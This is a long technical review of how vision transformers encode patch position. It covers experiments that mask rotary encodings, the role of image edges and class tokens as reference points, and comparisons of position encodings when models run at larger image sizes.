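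In *Denoising Vision Transformers*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2024) also found evidence that position does contribute to differences between crops. They took many crops of one image and described each output token as the sum of a content term for its place in the scene, a position term for its place in the crop, and a small residual. They then used the content term to segment images and scored the results by the overlap between predicted and true regions. For DINOv2, the score was 67.8 when they fitted the content term alone, 70.8 when they fitted it together with a position term, and 70.9 when they also added the residual.

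Part of DINOv2's output therefore depends on position in the crop, regardless of what the image shows, and separating out that part leaves cleaner content. But the method has no term for the surrounding content in a crop. Its effects would mostly average out over many random crops or go into the residual, so the scores do not measure the size of those effects in any one pair.

Some later systems overcome the mismatch. VGGT, a model that reconstructs scenes from several views, encodes each view with DINOv2 and then processes the views together in 24 further layers. When Shi and colleagues gave it overlapping crops, the similarity between matching tokens fell until about layers 6 to 10, then rose to almost 1 by the last layers at all three offsets. From layer 13 onwards, a small network trained on single tokens could still identify each token's row and column almost perfectly. Matching tokens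 must therefore still differ enough to encode their columns, because the same piece of the scene has a different column number in each crop.

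## Editing position in rotary models

A rotary model encodes position only by rotating the queries and keys inside each attention layer, so it has no position vectors to delete or shuffle. Mannes and colleagues therefore edit the rotations, in four pretrained models. Two are classifiers that Heo and colleagues released, naver ViT-B, which has 12 heads per layer, and the smaller naver ViT-S, which has 6. The third, reg1-gap, is a ViT-B classifier that has a register token and averages its patch tokens instead of using a class token. The fourth is DINOv3 ViT-B.

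### Rotation masking

Each head in these models has 32 rotation planes, half for rows and half for columns. To mask a plane, the researchers replace its rotation with the identity by setting the sine to 0 and the cosine to 1. A masked row plane compares two patches as if they were in the same row. The edit leaves the other planes, the values, and the content of the queries and keys unchanged. The researchers can mask one axis, a range of blocks or a single head, and can undo the edit exactly.

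*Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* applies a similar change to language models before training, leaving the slowest planes unrotated, and finds that models with 2 billion parameters do as well or better. Unlike masking, which shows what a trained model depends on, this experiment shows what a model can learn to do without.

Masking every plane in every block reduces SSDC on shuffled images to between 0.011 and 0.018, and row and column probe accuracy to about chance (7.1%). This follows from the algebra of attention, since nothing else in these models distinguishes one position from another. Masking a single axis is more informative. The table gives probe accuracy at block 4, where all four models have already built most of their spatial structure.

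| Model | Row probe: intact | Rows masked | Columns masked | Column probe: intact | Rows masked | Columns masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| naver ViT-B | 65.5% | 7.8% | 71.7% | 62.6% | 63.4% | 7.8% |
| reg1-gap | 69.7% | 7.8% | 74.2% | 69.2% | 69.8% | 7.6% |
| DINOv3 | 75.4% | 8.2% | 81.7% | 77.2% | 70.3% | 8.3% |
| naver ViT-S | 36.0% | 7.8% | 31.0% | 50.2% | 49.7% | 7.9% |

Masking the row planes always removes row information and mostly spares column information, and masking the column planes does the reverse. In DINOv3, however, masking the row planes lowers the column probe's score by 7 points. Masking them only in blocks 0–5 causes a larger drop, from 83.9% to 64.7% at block 6. The researchers attribute this to how DINOv3's planes are divided between the axes, but each plane still rotates with only one coordinate, so it isn't clear how the division would cause the drop. They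 also suggest that the DINO training objective may be responsible, because the absolute-position model trained with DINO shows the largest such drop in its group. The objective can't be the whole explanation, since masking the column planes in naver ViT-S, an ordinary classifier, lowers its row score by 5 points.

As a control, the researchers masked 16 random planes in two of the models, and probe accuracy didn't fall to chance on either axis. In naver ViT-B, both probes still scored around 41%, but SSDC fell to 0.05, lower than when either axis was masked (0.16 and 0.23). A large fall in SSDC therefore doesn't mean that an equally large share of the position information is lost.

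### Why sparse autoencoders failed

The researchers first tried the method that had worked on absolute models, where a sparse autoencoder (SAE) found about 20 features for bands of rows and columns. In naver ViT-B, passing the hidden states through an SAE raised SSDC by up to 0.214 before any features were edited. The same step changed SSDC by about 0.06 in two absolute models. In DINOv3, zeroing 22 features lowered SSDC from 0.948 to 0.863, a drop of about 9%. The researchers had set a 30% drop in advance as the minimum for a usable edit.

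They conclude that rotary models contain no features comparable to the row and column bands. But failing to find such features with an unreliable tool is weak evidence that they don't exist, and the screen gives narrow bands higher scores. A feature that rises steadily from zero in the top row to a maximum in the bottom row has a selectivity of only 2, because its peak is twice its average. The most selective features in DINOv3 reach 1.8, compared with averages of 5.2 to 9.8 for the absolute models. Smooth gradients would produce similarly low scores, and DINOv3 has single channels that follow a patch's location, increasingly so in later layers.

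### How an edge supplies a reference point

Rotations give attention only the offset between two patches, yet a probe can read a patch's absolute row and column. To compute absolute position from offsets, the network needs a fixed reference point, which the edge of the grid can provide through the softmax.

Suppose a head attends most to the patch immediately to the left. Before the softmax divides by the total, that patch has a weight of 8, the other 13 patches in its row have a weight of 1 each, and the class token has a weight of 4.

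Column 5: the total is 8 + 13 + 4 = 25, so the class token receives 4/25, or 16%.

Column 1: there is no patch to the left, so the total is 14 + 4 = 18, and the class token receives 22%.

The leftmost patch therefore takes in more of the class token's value than any other patch does, which marks it as an edge patch. In the next layer, the patch in column 2 can use the same kind of head to attend to the marked patch on its left, and later layers can repeat this for columns further in. A head with a broader attention pattern would mark several columns at once.

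At the left edge of the image, a head that normally copies each patch's left-hand neighbour has to average over other patches instead, and later layers could detect the difference. This mechanism would fail if there were no class token and all the patches were identical, because every weighted average would then be the same, but patches in real images differ.

### Tokens without a rotation

The class token and registers offer a second reference point because the models don't rotate them. When a patch in column c attends to an unrotated token, only the patch's own rotation remains, and a column plane with frequency θ contributes:

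|q||k|·cos(φ − θc)

This depends on c itself, so the unrotated token acts as a landmark at column zero.

In *Rotary Masked Autoencoders are Versatile Learners*, Zivanovic, Di Gioia and colleagues (2025) prove that a learned class token at position zero allows a rotary model to recover absolute position. For any chosen position, they construct a class-token key whose score with a given query is highest when the query is at that position. In their test, a model received ten identical inputs at random positions between 0 and 50 and had to predict each position. The mean squared error was between 0.003 and 0.06 with the class token, depending on model size, and about 200 without it, which is roughly what a model would get by always guessing the midpoint.

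The failure without a class token was unavoidable because the inputs were identical and attention could only average identical values, so it doesn't show that a ViT needs the token. Zivanovic and colleagues also point out that without the token, shifting all the positions together changes nothing. But a ViT can still compute where a patch lies relative to the rest of the grid, and the grid always has the same first column.

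### Comparing the two reference points

To find out which reference point matters, Mannes and colleagues grouped probe accuracy by distance from the nearest edge. At block 4, accuracy fell steadily with distance, from 95–100% for edge patches to 14–56% for central ones, and edge patches still had an advantage at block 11. The edge mechanism predicts this pattern, while the formula for unrotated tokens gives no reason to expect higher accuracy near the edge.

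The researchers then blocked attention from the patches to the class and register tokens in every block. Accuracy on edge patches stayed at 72–91% at block 4, while accuracy at the centre fell further. The table gives the other effects as values before and after blocking.

| Measure | naver ViT-B | naver ViT-S | reg1-gap | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSDC, block 4 | 0.47 → 0.26 | 0.37 → 0.25 | 0.69 → 0.40 | 0.95 → 0.19 |
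| SSDC, block 11 | 0.40 → 0.38 | 0.36 → 0.42 | 0.43 → 0.46 | 0.85 → 0.54 |
| Exact-position probe, block 4 | 28.4% → 11.5% | 15.6% → 7.2% | 31.6% → 13.5% | 31.9% → 5.5% |
| ImageNet accuracy | 84.6% → 82.8% | 81.3% → 73.3% | 83.9% → 74.4% | – |

The edge is evidently enough to identify the outermost rows and columns. But the extra tokens matter more than the researchers suggest when they conclude that absolute position comes from the edge and the tokens only add to it. Blocking the tokens more than halves exact-position accuracy in every model. In DINOv3, which has a class token and four registers, blocking them also removes four-fifths of the early SSDC, and the structure doesn't fully return by block 11.

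Some of the damage may have little to do with position, because the extra tokens also hold information about the whole image. The opposite test would remove the edge and keep the tokens, for instance by training a model whose rotations wrap around so that the last column is next to the first. That would show how much the unrotated tokens can do without an edge.

### Zero padding and causal masks

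Convolutional networks can also encode position, even though a convolution applies the same small filter everywhere. In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) froze a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet and trained a small readout network to turn its features into a left-to-right gradient. On photographs, the output had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the true gradient. The correlation was just as high on plain black images, which have no content that could indicate location. When the same readout was applied directly to the pixels of photographs, the correlation was 0.01.

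The information comes largely from zero padding, the border of zeros that keeps a convolutional layer's output the same size as its input. When Islam and colleagues removed the padding from VGG-16 without retraining it, the correlation on photographs fell to 0.38. When they added two pixels of padding to the readout that worked directly on pixels, its score rose from 0.01 to 0.40. Later VGG layers also allowed a better readout than early ones (0.66 compared with 0.10), as expected if information from the border spreads inwards layer by layer. In a follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) report that networks without padding do not encode position. A ViT has no zeros beyond its edge, so its attention has to detect that patches are missing.

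Rotary language models also distinguish absolute positions. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) measured how much absolute position helps explain attention scores beyond what offset explains. They trace much of the effect to the causal mask, which restricts each token to itself and earlier tokens, so that the softmax total for the third token, for example, has only three terms. Removing the mask reduced their measure to 9–35% of its normal value in three models. The effect was strongest for the first five tokens, just as location is easiest to read at the edge of an image.

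Ruscio and colleagues assume that without the mask, the softmax total no longer depends on position, since every token then has the same number of terms. But the offsets in those terms still differ, because the first token has no neighbours before it and the last has none after it. The same is true in a ViT, so some of the effect that remains in the language models may also come from the ends of the sequence.

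### A one-layer test

*What DINO saw* tests which position signals let a single attention layer produce coordinates. The input is a fixed 32×32 array of random values, and the layer has to output a smooth gradient from left to right and another from top to bottom. Layers with learned, sinusoidal or rotary signals can do this, but layers with no position signal or with ALiBi, which penalises attention in proportion to distance, cannot.

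The result confirms that rotary encoding can produce coordinates without a class token, but it doesn't show that the edge is the reference point. The random input never changes, so the layer could learn to use a few distinctive values as landmarks and measure offsets from them. The failure without a position signal rules out a simple lookup from value to coordinate, but it doesn't rule out using landmarks and offsets together.

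The ALiBi result may also depend on the version of ALiBi used. When the same researchers fine-tune full models with ALiBi, they make distances wrap around the edges, so no patch is closer to an edge than any other. They also cap the penalty at 1, so if all patches have equal content, the nearest receives at most 2.7 times as much weight as the farthest. If the one-layer test used these settings, it removed the edge and most of ALiBi's preference for nearby patches. Ordinary ALiBi would keep the edge, but it would still treat left and right alike because its penalty depends only on distance.

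### Restoring rotations halfway through

Each block of a rotary model applies the rotations again, so later blocks can supply position even if early ones did not. Mannes and colleagues masked every rotation in blocks 0–5 and left them on from block 6. They then measured SSDC on shuffled images as the tokens entered block 11, scaled so that 0 is the value with all rotations masked and 1 is the value for the intact model. The four models scored between 0.50 and 0.71, so the later rotations restored at least half of the lost structure. The table compares other ranges of masked blocks in two of the models.

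| Blocks with rotations masked | naver ViT-B | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| 0–5 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 0–8 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| 4–7 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| 6–11 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| 4–11 | 0.08 | 0.64 |

In naver ViT-B, the structure in late blocks depends mostly on the later rotations. When only blocks 0–3 have rotations, almost none of that structure remains by block 11. In DINOv3, structure forms early and persists, so masking blocks 6–11 has little effect on it. The two models differ in training objective, data and number of extra tokens, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these differences.

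Activation patching also shows that naver ViT-B builds structure gradually. On shuffled images, attention raises SSDC in each of blocks 0–7, with the largest gains in blocks 4 and 5. Copying block 5's attention output from a normal run into a shuffled run restores 45% of the SSDC that shuffling had removed at that point. An output from a different photograph works just as well, which suggests that the restored structure reflects position.

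During the recovery, the later blocks are probably doing much the same as they do in the intact model, since nothing in training would have taught these networks to cope with missing rotations. The researchers call the recovery "rebuilding", which may misleadingly suggest a repair process. In absolute models, position doesn't return after the researchers delete its features, but this contrast is partly built into the experiment because only the rotary models get their position signal back, at block 6. A closer comparison would add the position embeddings to the absolute models again at a later block.

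Recovery is weaker for the exact row or column. When the researchers masked one axis in blocks 0–5, the probe for that axis recovered only 21–47% of its lost accuracy by block 11. The probe for the other axis usually stayed at or above its intact level, but ended at about 80% in DINOv3 with rows masked and in naver ViT-S with columns masked.

### Heads that restore one axis

To find the heads responsible, the researchers kept one head's rotations masked in blocks 6–11 while the other heads recovered. They ranked the heads by how much this reduced SSDC, then measured how the highest-ranked heads affected each axis. The table gives some of the results in percentage points of probe accuracy, averaged over blocks 7–11. Differences below about 1.2 points are within the noise.

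| Model and head | Row accuracy lost | Column accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| naver ViT-B, head 6 | 5.2 | 0.1 |
| reg1-gap, head 7 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| reg1-gap, head 3 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| DINOv3, head 2 | 0.9 | 9.3 |
| DINOv3, head 1 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| naver ViT-S, head 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Several heads clearly restore one axis, but the split between row heads and column heads is incomplete. In naver ViT-B, all four heads tested affect rows more than columns, so the heads that restore its columns are still unknown. The column probe in this model also recovers only about half as much as the row probe, which leaves less for any one head to affect.

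Each "head" here is a group of six heads with the same index, such as head 6 in each of blocks 6–11. These heads share no parameters, so a large effect could come from one of them or from several. Masking one head in one block at a time would settle this.

The next table shows the effect on ImageNet classification. The top head is the one whose masking lowers SSDC the most during recovery. The researchers identified it before measuring accuracy.

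| | naver ViT-B | reg1-gap | naver ViT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, intact | 84.6% | 83.9% | 81.3% |
| Accuracy, blocks 0–5 masked | 70.5% | 56.3% | 48.7% |
| Accuracy, all rotations masked | 38.8% | 29.5% | 24.0% |
| Further points lost: top head masked in blocks 6–11 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 7.6 |
| Further points lost: next most costly head | 3.4 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| Points lost: top head masked, blocks 0–5 intact | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

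The further losses are relative to the accuracy with blocks 0–5 masked. The top head causes the largest loss in all three classifiers. If the SSDC ranking were uninformative, this would happen by chance once in 864 times. An earlier run on different images gave similar losses, from 4.4 to 8.8 points. The result holds only when the early rotations are missing. In otherwise intact models, some other head always causes a slightly larger loss, and no head causes a loss of more than 1.8 points. So each of these heads matters much more when the network has lost its early position information.

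In naver ViT-S, the top head has the largest effect on accuracy but no clear effect on either the row or the column probe.

As a further control, the researchers applied rotations for the wrong positions to the top head instead of masking its rotations. Accuracy fell by 3.5 to 6.2 points, about as much as with masking, so the loss probably comes from the lack of correct position information and not from the model being unused to missing rotations.

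In blocks 6–11, the top two restoring heads attended to nearer patches in all four models than the two heads that matter most for SSDC at block 4 in normal use, and they spread their attention less widely. The difference in distance ranged from 0.05 patches in naver ViT-B to 0.87 in DINOv3. We might have expected restoring heads to attend to distant patches to find the image's edges. The groups are small, however, and a difference in the same direction in all four models would occur by chance one time in eight. The finding also doesn't explain how the heads restore position.

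### A model with both signals

Heo and colleagues also released a ViT-B with both learned embeddings and rotary encoding, which lets researchers remove either signal from the same trained network. Mannes and colleagues measured its SSDC on shuffled images:

| | Through block 6 | Block 8 | Block 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | – | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Rotations masked | Close to intact or above | 0.23 | 0.09 |
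| Embeddings removed | Near zero until block 3, then rising | 0.35 | 0.42 |

The embeddings supply the early structure and the rotations the late, much as each does in models that have only one of these signals.

Masking the rotations lowers the hybrid's ImageNet accuracy from 80.5% to 37.4%, even though the exact-position probe at block 4 improves from 85.1% to 88.6%. That accuracy is close to the 38.8% of naver ViT-B with all its rotations masked, which leaves that model with no position information. The embeddings alone therefore seem to do almost nothing to preserve the hybrid's accuracy. A likely reason is that its later heads learned to find patches only through rotations. The researchers do not report the accuracy with only the embeddings removed, so we don't know how much the classifier depends on them.

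This matters for vision-language models such as Qwen3-VL, whose encoders add rotary encoding to networks that already have learned position embeddings. These encoders may depend on the rotations in the same way, but they are trained differently, and results from one small classifier are weak evidence about them.

### Model size and training recipe

DeiT-III, which uses learned embeddings, and naver ViT-B are the only pair of models in the study with different position signals but the same training recipe. Assigning positions to the wrong patches lowers accuracy from about 84.6% to 32% in DeiT-III and about 34% in naver ViT-B. Similar drops are expected, because either edit amounts to scrambling the picture. Removing the signal lowers accuracy to 23.5% in DeiT-III and 38.8% in naver ViT-B. Deleting an embedding changes every token that enters the network, while masking rotations does not,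 so this gap doesn't show that absolute models rely more on position.

All the models are ViT-B or ViT-S, and the experiments on edges and restored structure use images of 224×224 pixels. On the resulting 14×14 grid, no patch is more than six steps from the nearest edge. A larger grid has patches much farther from any edge. For those patches, the edges may be a weaker reference point and the unrotated tokens may matter more.

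## Running a model at a new image size

A ViT's attention and MLP weights don't depend on the number of patches, so the same network can process a grid of any size. Only the position signal has to change. A ViT-B/16 trained at 224×224 pixels divides each training image into 14 columns of patches. An image 384 pixels wide has 24 columns and one 1,024 pixels wide has 64, so the user has to choose signals for positions that never occurred in training.

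*LookHere* (Fuller, Kyrollos and colleagues, 2024) lists three ways to use a larger image: enlarge the patches, leave gaps between them, or add more patches. The first two can keep the old grid, but they compress or skip pixels. Adding patches keeps all the detail.

### Interpolating learned embeddings

Dosovitskiy and colleagues warn that learned position vectors may lose their meaning on a larger grid, so they interpolate the vectors according to each patch's place in the image. When the grid grows from 14 to 24 columns, the centre of new column j falls at 14/24 × (j − ½) + ½ on the old grid. The table shows the first four new columns under linear interpolation. The table's last column gives the interpolated value of a hypothetical vector entry that is +1 in odd columns and −1 in even columns on the old grid.

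| New column | Place on old grid | Mixture of old columns | Alternating entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | All column 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.38 | 62.5% column 1, 37.5% column 2 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.96 | 4% column 1, 96% column 2 | −0.92 |
| 4 | 2.54 | 46% column 2, 54% column 3 | 0.08 |

Rows work the same way, so most new patches receive a mixture of four old vectors. The more common bicubic method mixes sixteen.

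Interpolation preserves the broad layout but blurs fine distinctions. Patches in the middle of the image still get vectors from the middle of the old grid, and if each old vector is a row code plus a column code, so is each new one. The alternating entry used to separate every column from the next at full strength, but now it is close to zero in column 4. Neighbouring vectors also differ less, because one step in the new grid covers only 0.58 of a step in the old one.

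As a result, an offset head that attended one patch to the left in training would now favour a point about 1.7 patches to the left. If the new image is an enlarged copy of the old one, that is the same distance in the scene, so the head still links the same parts of an object. But each patch now shows a smaller piece of the object than in training.

The formula for sinusoidal embeddings also gives vectors for positions outside the old grid, but using them can be much less accurate than rescaling all positions to fit the original range. In *Parabolic Positional Encoding*, Øhrstrøm, Cabral Muchacho and colleagues (2026) trained a ViT-B at 224 pixels and tested it at 1,024. ImageNet accuracy fell from 79.9% to 9.3% with new vectors for columns 15 to 64, but only to 56.0% when they rescaled the positions.

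### Windows and repeated patterns

Interpolation works best when position vectors change smoothly across the image. *Window Attention is Bugged* (2023) describes a ViT variant, Hiera, whose learned position embeddings instead repeat every eight tokens. At 224 pixels, Hiera starts with a grid of 56×56 tokens, and its early layers compute attention only within windows of 8×8 tokens, so the repetition matches the windows. The researchers think this happens because all windows share the same query, key and value matrices, so training pushes them towards the same spatial pattern. The repetition is much stronger after masked-autoencoder pretraining, which removes most of the windows from each image, than after supervised training.

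At 256 pixels, the grid has 64 columns, or eight windows. Interpolation stretches the repeating pattern in the position embeddings from 8 tokens to 9.1, but the windows stay 8 tokens wide. By the start of the fifth window, the pattern is half a period out of step with the windows, so a token in the corner of a window may receive a vector learned for the middle.

Fine-tuning on larger images normally raises accuracy, but Hiera-L's accuracy fell from 85.6% at 224 pixels to 85.2% at 256. The largest model, Hiera-H, reached 86.9% at 224 pixels but only 86.7% at 384. These drops remain after the whole network has been fine-tuned, so they were probably larger before fine-tuning.

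The fix is to learn two sets of position vectors and add them together. One set covers an 8×8 window and repeats across the image without stretching. The other is a coarse 7×7 grid for the whole image, which can be interpolated safely. With this change, Hiera-L's accuracy rose from 85.7% at 224 pixels to 86.0% at 256, and Hiera-H's rose from 86.8% to 87.3% at 384.

A related problem affects ViTDet, an object detector built on an ordinary ViT. The ViT is pretrained with global attention on a 14×14 grid of patches. For detection, the developers enlarge the images to 1,024 pixels and restrict attention in all but four layers to 14×14 windows. After interpolation, each window covers only about a fifth of the original range of positions in each direction, although those layers were trained on the full range.

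Repeating the original 14×14 embedding in every window solves this. The four global layers then use learned relative embeddings to distinguish the windows. For ViT-L, detection accuracy on the COCO dataset rose only from 55.6 to 55.8, but the time per image fell from 97 to 68 milliseconds because the other layers no longer needed relative embeddings. In a version without relative embeddings, repeating the original embedding raised accuracy more, from 54.6 to 55.0, so the original detector's relative embeddings had apparently compensated for part of the error.

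### Two ways to extend rotary encoding

Rotary encoding has a formula for every position, but the user still has to choose between two ways of numbering the patches. If a model trained on 14 columns of patches is run on 64, the user can keep the training spacing and number the columns 0 to 63. Neighbouring patches then differ by the same angle as before, but offsets above 13 did not occur in training. The user can instead multiply every coordinate by 14/64, which keeps offsets close to their old range but shrinks the angle between neighbours.

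The table shows the cosine for three rotation planes when the query and key are identical.

| Grid | Column offset | Fast plane (θ = 1) | Middle plane (θ = 0.1) | Slowest plane (θ = 0.013) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 columns | 1 | 0.54 | 0.995 | 0.9999 |
| 14 columns | 13 | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.985 |
| 64 columns, same spacing | 1 | 0.54 | 0.995 | 0.9999 |
| 64 columns, same spacing | 63 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
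| 64 columns, rescaled | 1 | 0.98 | 0.9998 | 1.0000 |
| 64 columns, rescaled | 63 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.983 |

With the original spacing, the middle plane makes a full turn across the image, so it no longer distinguishes the far edge from the query's own column. The value of the slowest plane, which barely varied in training, now falls by a third. Rescaling avoids both problems, but the fast plane then barely distinguishes neighbouring patches.

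Rescaling should therefore lower accuracy on slightly larger images and raise it on much larger ones. Øhrstrøm and colleagues found this for axial rotary encoding. Rescaling lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 0.8 points between 320 and 512 pixels, made little difference at 640, and raised it from 42.3% to 59.8% at 1,024.

YaRN, a method from language models, combines the two choices by slowing the planes that rotate slowly and leaving the fast ones mostly unchanged. The fast planes already complete full turns during training, so larger offsets give them no new angles. Relative bias tables have no entries for new offsets, and Heo and colleagues note that the usual remedy is to fill the missing entries with zeros.

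### More patches in every softmax

A larger grid also spreads attention more thinly, whatever the encoding. Suppose a head gives the left-hand neighbour 200 times the weight of any other patch before the softmax divides by the total. At 224 pixels there are 195 other patches, so the neighbour receives 200/395, or 51%, of the attention. It receives 26% at 384 pixels and only 5% at 1,024 pixels. To restore the 51% share at 1,024 pixels, the neighbour's score would have to rise by about 3.0, the natural logarithm of 4,096/196.

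The dilution of attention at larger image sizes mainly harms heads that need information from a fixed number of patches. Heads that select patches by content are less affected. In an enlarged copy of a photograph, a dog that covered 20 patches at 224 pixels covers about 420 at 1,024, so its share of the attention stays about the same.

A model can spread its attention widely and still be accurate. Heo and colleagues compared ViT-B models with learned and rotary position signals at several image sizes. In the middle layers, the rotary models spread their attention over more patches and longer distances, and the difference was larger at sizes other than the training size. Yet the rotary models were more accurate on large images.

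### Early comparisons of learned and rotary signals

In 2024, Heo and colleagues trained these models on 224-pixel images, using the same recipe for each position signal. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for ViT-B at other image sizes, without further training.

| Position signal | 96 px | 144 px | 224 px | 320 px | 384 px | 512 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 57.6% | 79.1% | 83.4% | 83.5% | 82.8% | 80.5% |
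| Axial rotary | 66.9% | 78.9% | 83.6% | 84.3% | 83.9% | 82.0% |
| Mixed rotary | 68.1% | 79.4% | 83.8% | 84.7% | 84.4% | 82.9% |
| Learned and mixed rotary | 70.2% | 79.7% | 83.8% | 84.6% | 84.3% | 82.4% |

All four models do slightly better at 320 pixels than at their training size. Fuller and colleagues say that a larger image helps most with small objects, because they then cover more patches. By 512 pixels, the disadvantages outweigh this benefit.

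Rotary signals have a modest advantage on large images and a bigger one on very small images. A 96-pixel image has only six rows and columns of patches, so a rotary model has been trained on every offset in it. Its accuracy still falls by about 16 points, presumably because so much detail is missing. The learned model's accuracy falls by ten points more, which suggests that shrinking the learned grid also reduces accuracy.

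Adding learned embeddings to mixed rotary encoding helps on images smaller than the training size and hurts slightly on larger ones. Many vision-language encoders now use both, but they train on images of varying size and may behave differently.

### Encodings that favour nearby patches

LookHere replaces position vectors and rotations with restrictions on attention. In a ViT-B, eight of the 12 heads can attend only in one direction, such as up, or down and to the left, within a fixed angle of view. The other four can attend anywhere. A penalty that grows with distance also lowers the attention scores. Fuller and colleagues built the directions into the heads because heads often learn rules such as "attend to the area above the query", which may fail when the position signal changes.

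The LookHere paper compared three versions of its position encoding with seven other encodings, training eight ViT-B models for each with different hyperparameters. The best LookHere version reached 73.2% accuracy at 1,024 pixels, 21.7 percentage points above axial rotary encoding.

Parabolic encoding, from February 2026, makes the preferred direction and distance depend on what the query patch contains. In one dimension, a key at offset Δ from the query receives this score:

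q · k + aΔ² + bΔ

The network computes a and b from the query's token, and a is always negative, so the position part has a single peak at Δ = −b/(2a). With a = −0.5 and b = −1, the peak is one patch to the left, and the score falls with squared distance from there. The full method adds up 50 such parabolas along learned directions. Cordonnier and colleagues used the same quadratic form to show that attention can reproduce a convolution, but their coefficients were fixed for each head.

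Øhrstrøm and colleagues trained a ViT-B at 224 pixels with each encoding, keeping the hyperparameters the same. The last column of the table gives accuracy at 1,024 pixels after rescaling the positions into their original range. Learned embeddings always need interpolation, which has the same effect as this rescaling.

| Encoding | 224 px | 384 px | 512 px | 768 px | 1,024 px | 1,024 px, rescaled |
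|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 79.2% | 78.1% | 75.1% | 67.4% | – | 57.3% |
| Sinusoidal | 79.9% | 72.6% | 57.5% | 27.2% | 9.3% | 56.0% |
| Axial rotary | 80.3% | 80.6% | 78.2% | 67.0% | 42.3% | 59.8% |
| Mixed rotary | 80.0% | 79.2% | 73.6% | 43.4% | 17.1% | 42.9% |
| ALiBi | 80.0% | 77.8% | 75.3% | 68.3% | 59.1% | 53.9% |
| LookHere | 80.5% | 81.1% | 79.7% | 74.2% | 64.4% | 59.0% |
| Parabolic | 80.6% | 81.7% | 81.3% | 79.2% | 74.9% | 54.8% |

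Parabolic encoding is 10.5 points ahead of the next-best encoding at 1,024 pixels with the original spacing. Its extra parameters don't explain the lead, which was still 9.6 points when the researchers enlarged the other models to match.

After rescaling (last column), every encoding except mixed rotary scores between 54% and 60%, including the one that had been far ahead and the one that had almost completely failed. So the advantage of the newer encodings depends on keeping the original spacing. They can keep it because they reduce the influence of distant patches, which limits both the effect of unfamiliar offsets and the competition in the softmax.

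An ablation with a smaller model supports this. Removing the squared-distance term lowered the score by 2.0 points at 224 pixels and 39.7 at 1,024. At 1,024 pixels, removing the direction term lowered it by 10.3 points, and making the coefficients independent of content lowered it by 5.8. However, a strong preference for nearby patches can make features less coherent across an object at large image sizes, as in some models fine-tuned with ALiBi.

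### Rotary encoding with evenly spaced directions

In *nD-RoPE*, Li, Wu and colleagues (June 2026) kept rotary encoding but changed the directions of its waves. Their version has three waves at each frequency, 120 degrees apart, while the axial form has waves along rows and columns. They chose fixed directions because the learned frequencies of mixed rotary encoding tend to cluster at low values and cover some directions poorly. The table shows ImageNet accuracy for ViT-S models trained at 224 pixels.

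| Encoding | 224 px | 512 px | 1,024 px | 1,024 px with YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 80.5% | 75.4% | 51.0% | – |
| Axial rotary | 80.9% | 76.1% | 20.6% | 48.0% |
| Mixed rotary | 80.9% | 79.1% | 16.6% | 43.5% |
| nD-RoPE | 81.1% | 79.5% | 35.5% | 68.5% |

At 1,024 pixels, learned embeddings beat every rotary version that doesn't use YaRN, the reverse of the order at 512 pixels. The comparison is uneven, though, because the learned vectors are stretched to fit the new grid, while the plain rotary models must handle offsets more than four times as large as any in training.

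With YaRN, nD-RoPE scores 20 points higher than axial encoding on ImageNet but only 1.3 points higher on videos from the Kinetics-400 dataset (59.2% compared with 57.9%). Li and colleagues chose YaRN's settings by grid search, which could inflate these scores if they searched on the test images.

### The same encoding in different studies

Scores for the same encoding vary so much between studies that the training recipe must matter a lot. The table compares accuracy at 1,024 pixels for models trained at 224.

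| Encoding | Fuller and colleagues | Øhrstrøm and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and training length | ViT-B, 150 epochs | ViT-B, 300 epochs | ViT-S, 400 epochs |
| Learned | 55.7% | 57.3% | 51.0% |
| Axial rotary | 51.4% | 42.3% | 20.6% |
| LookHere | 73.2% | 64.4% | – |

LookHere's score with ViT-B differs by almost nine points between two studies, a gap nearly as large as parabolic encoding's lead. Parabolic encoding scored 74.9%, less than two points above the score reported in LookHere's own paper. The ranking of mixed and axial rotary encoding also differs between studies. At 512 pixels, the mixed form was 0.9 points ahead in Heo and colleagues' ViT-B and 4.6 points behind in Øhrstrøm and colleagues'.

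The comparison by Fuller and colleagues is the fairest to each encoding because they tuned each one separately. Øhrstrøm and colleagues used the same training recipe throughout, which isolates the effect of the encoding but may suit some encodings better than others. It is unclear whether the nD-RoPE comparison also kept the recipe constant. The paper describes matched training, but its scores for the older encodings are within about a tenth of a point of those from Heo and colleagues at every size both papers report, and separate training runs rarely agree so closely. If the older models are the ones Heo and colleagues released, part of nD-RoPE's advantage could come from differences in training.

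Enlarging photographs to 1,024×1,024 also complicates testing, because most of the pixels may be interpolated. Fuller and colleagues therefore collected ImageNet-HR, a test set of 5,000 photographs, five per class, with real detail at that resolution.

### DINOv3's normalized coordinates

DINOv3 builds rescaling into its rotary encoding. Siméoni and colleagues give the patches coordinates from −1 to 1 along each axis, whatever the size of the image. A 256-pixel training image has 16 columns, so neighbouring patches are 2/16 = 0.125 apart. In a 512-pixel image, which has 32 columns, they are 0.0625 apart.

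In DINOv3, increasing the image size from 256 to 512 pixels would on its own halve the angle between neighbouring patches, as rescaling does in other models. Training prepares the network for such changes by randomly stretching or shrinking the coordinate box by a factor between 0.5 and 2. The patch spacing in a 256-pixel image can then be anywhere from 0.0625 to 0.25, a range that includes the spacing of an unscaled 512-pixel image. Training also includes small crops with seven columns, whose patches are even farther apart. The network therefore can't rely on a fixed angle between neighbouring patches. However, the random scaling doesn't add patches, so it doesn't train the network to handle attention spread over more of them.

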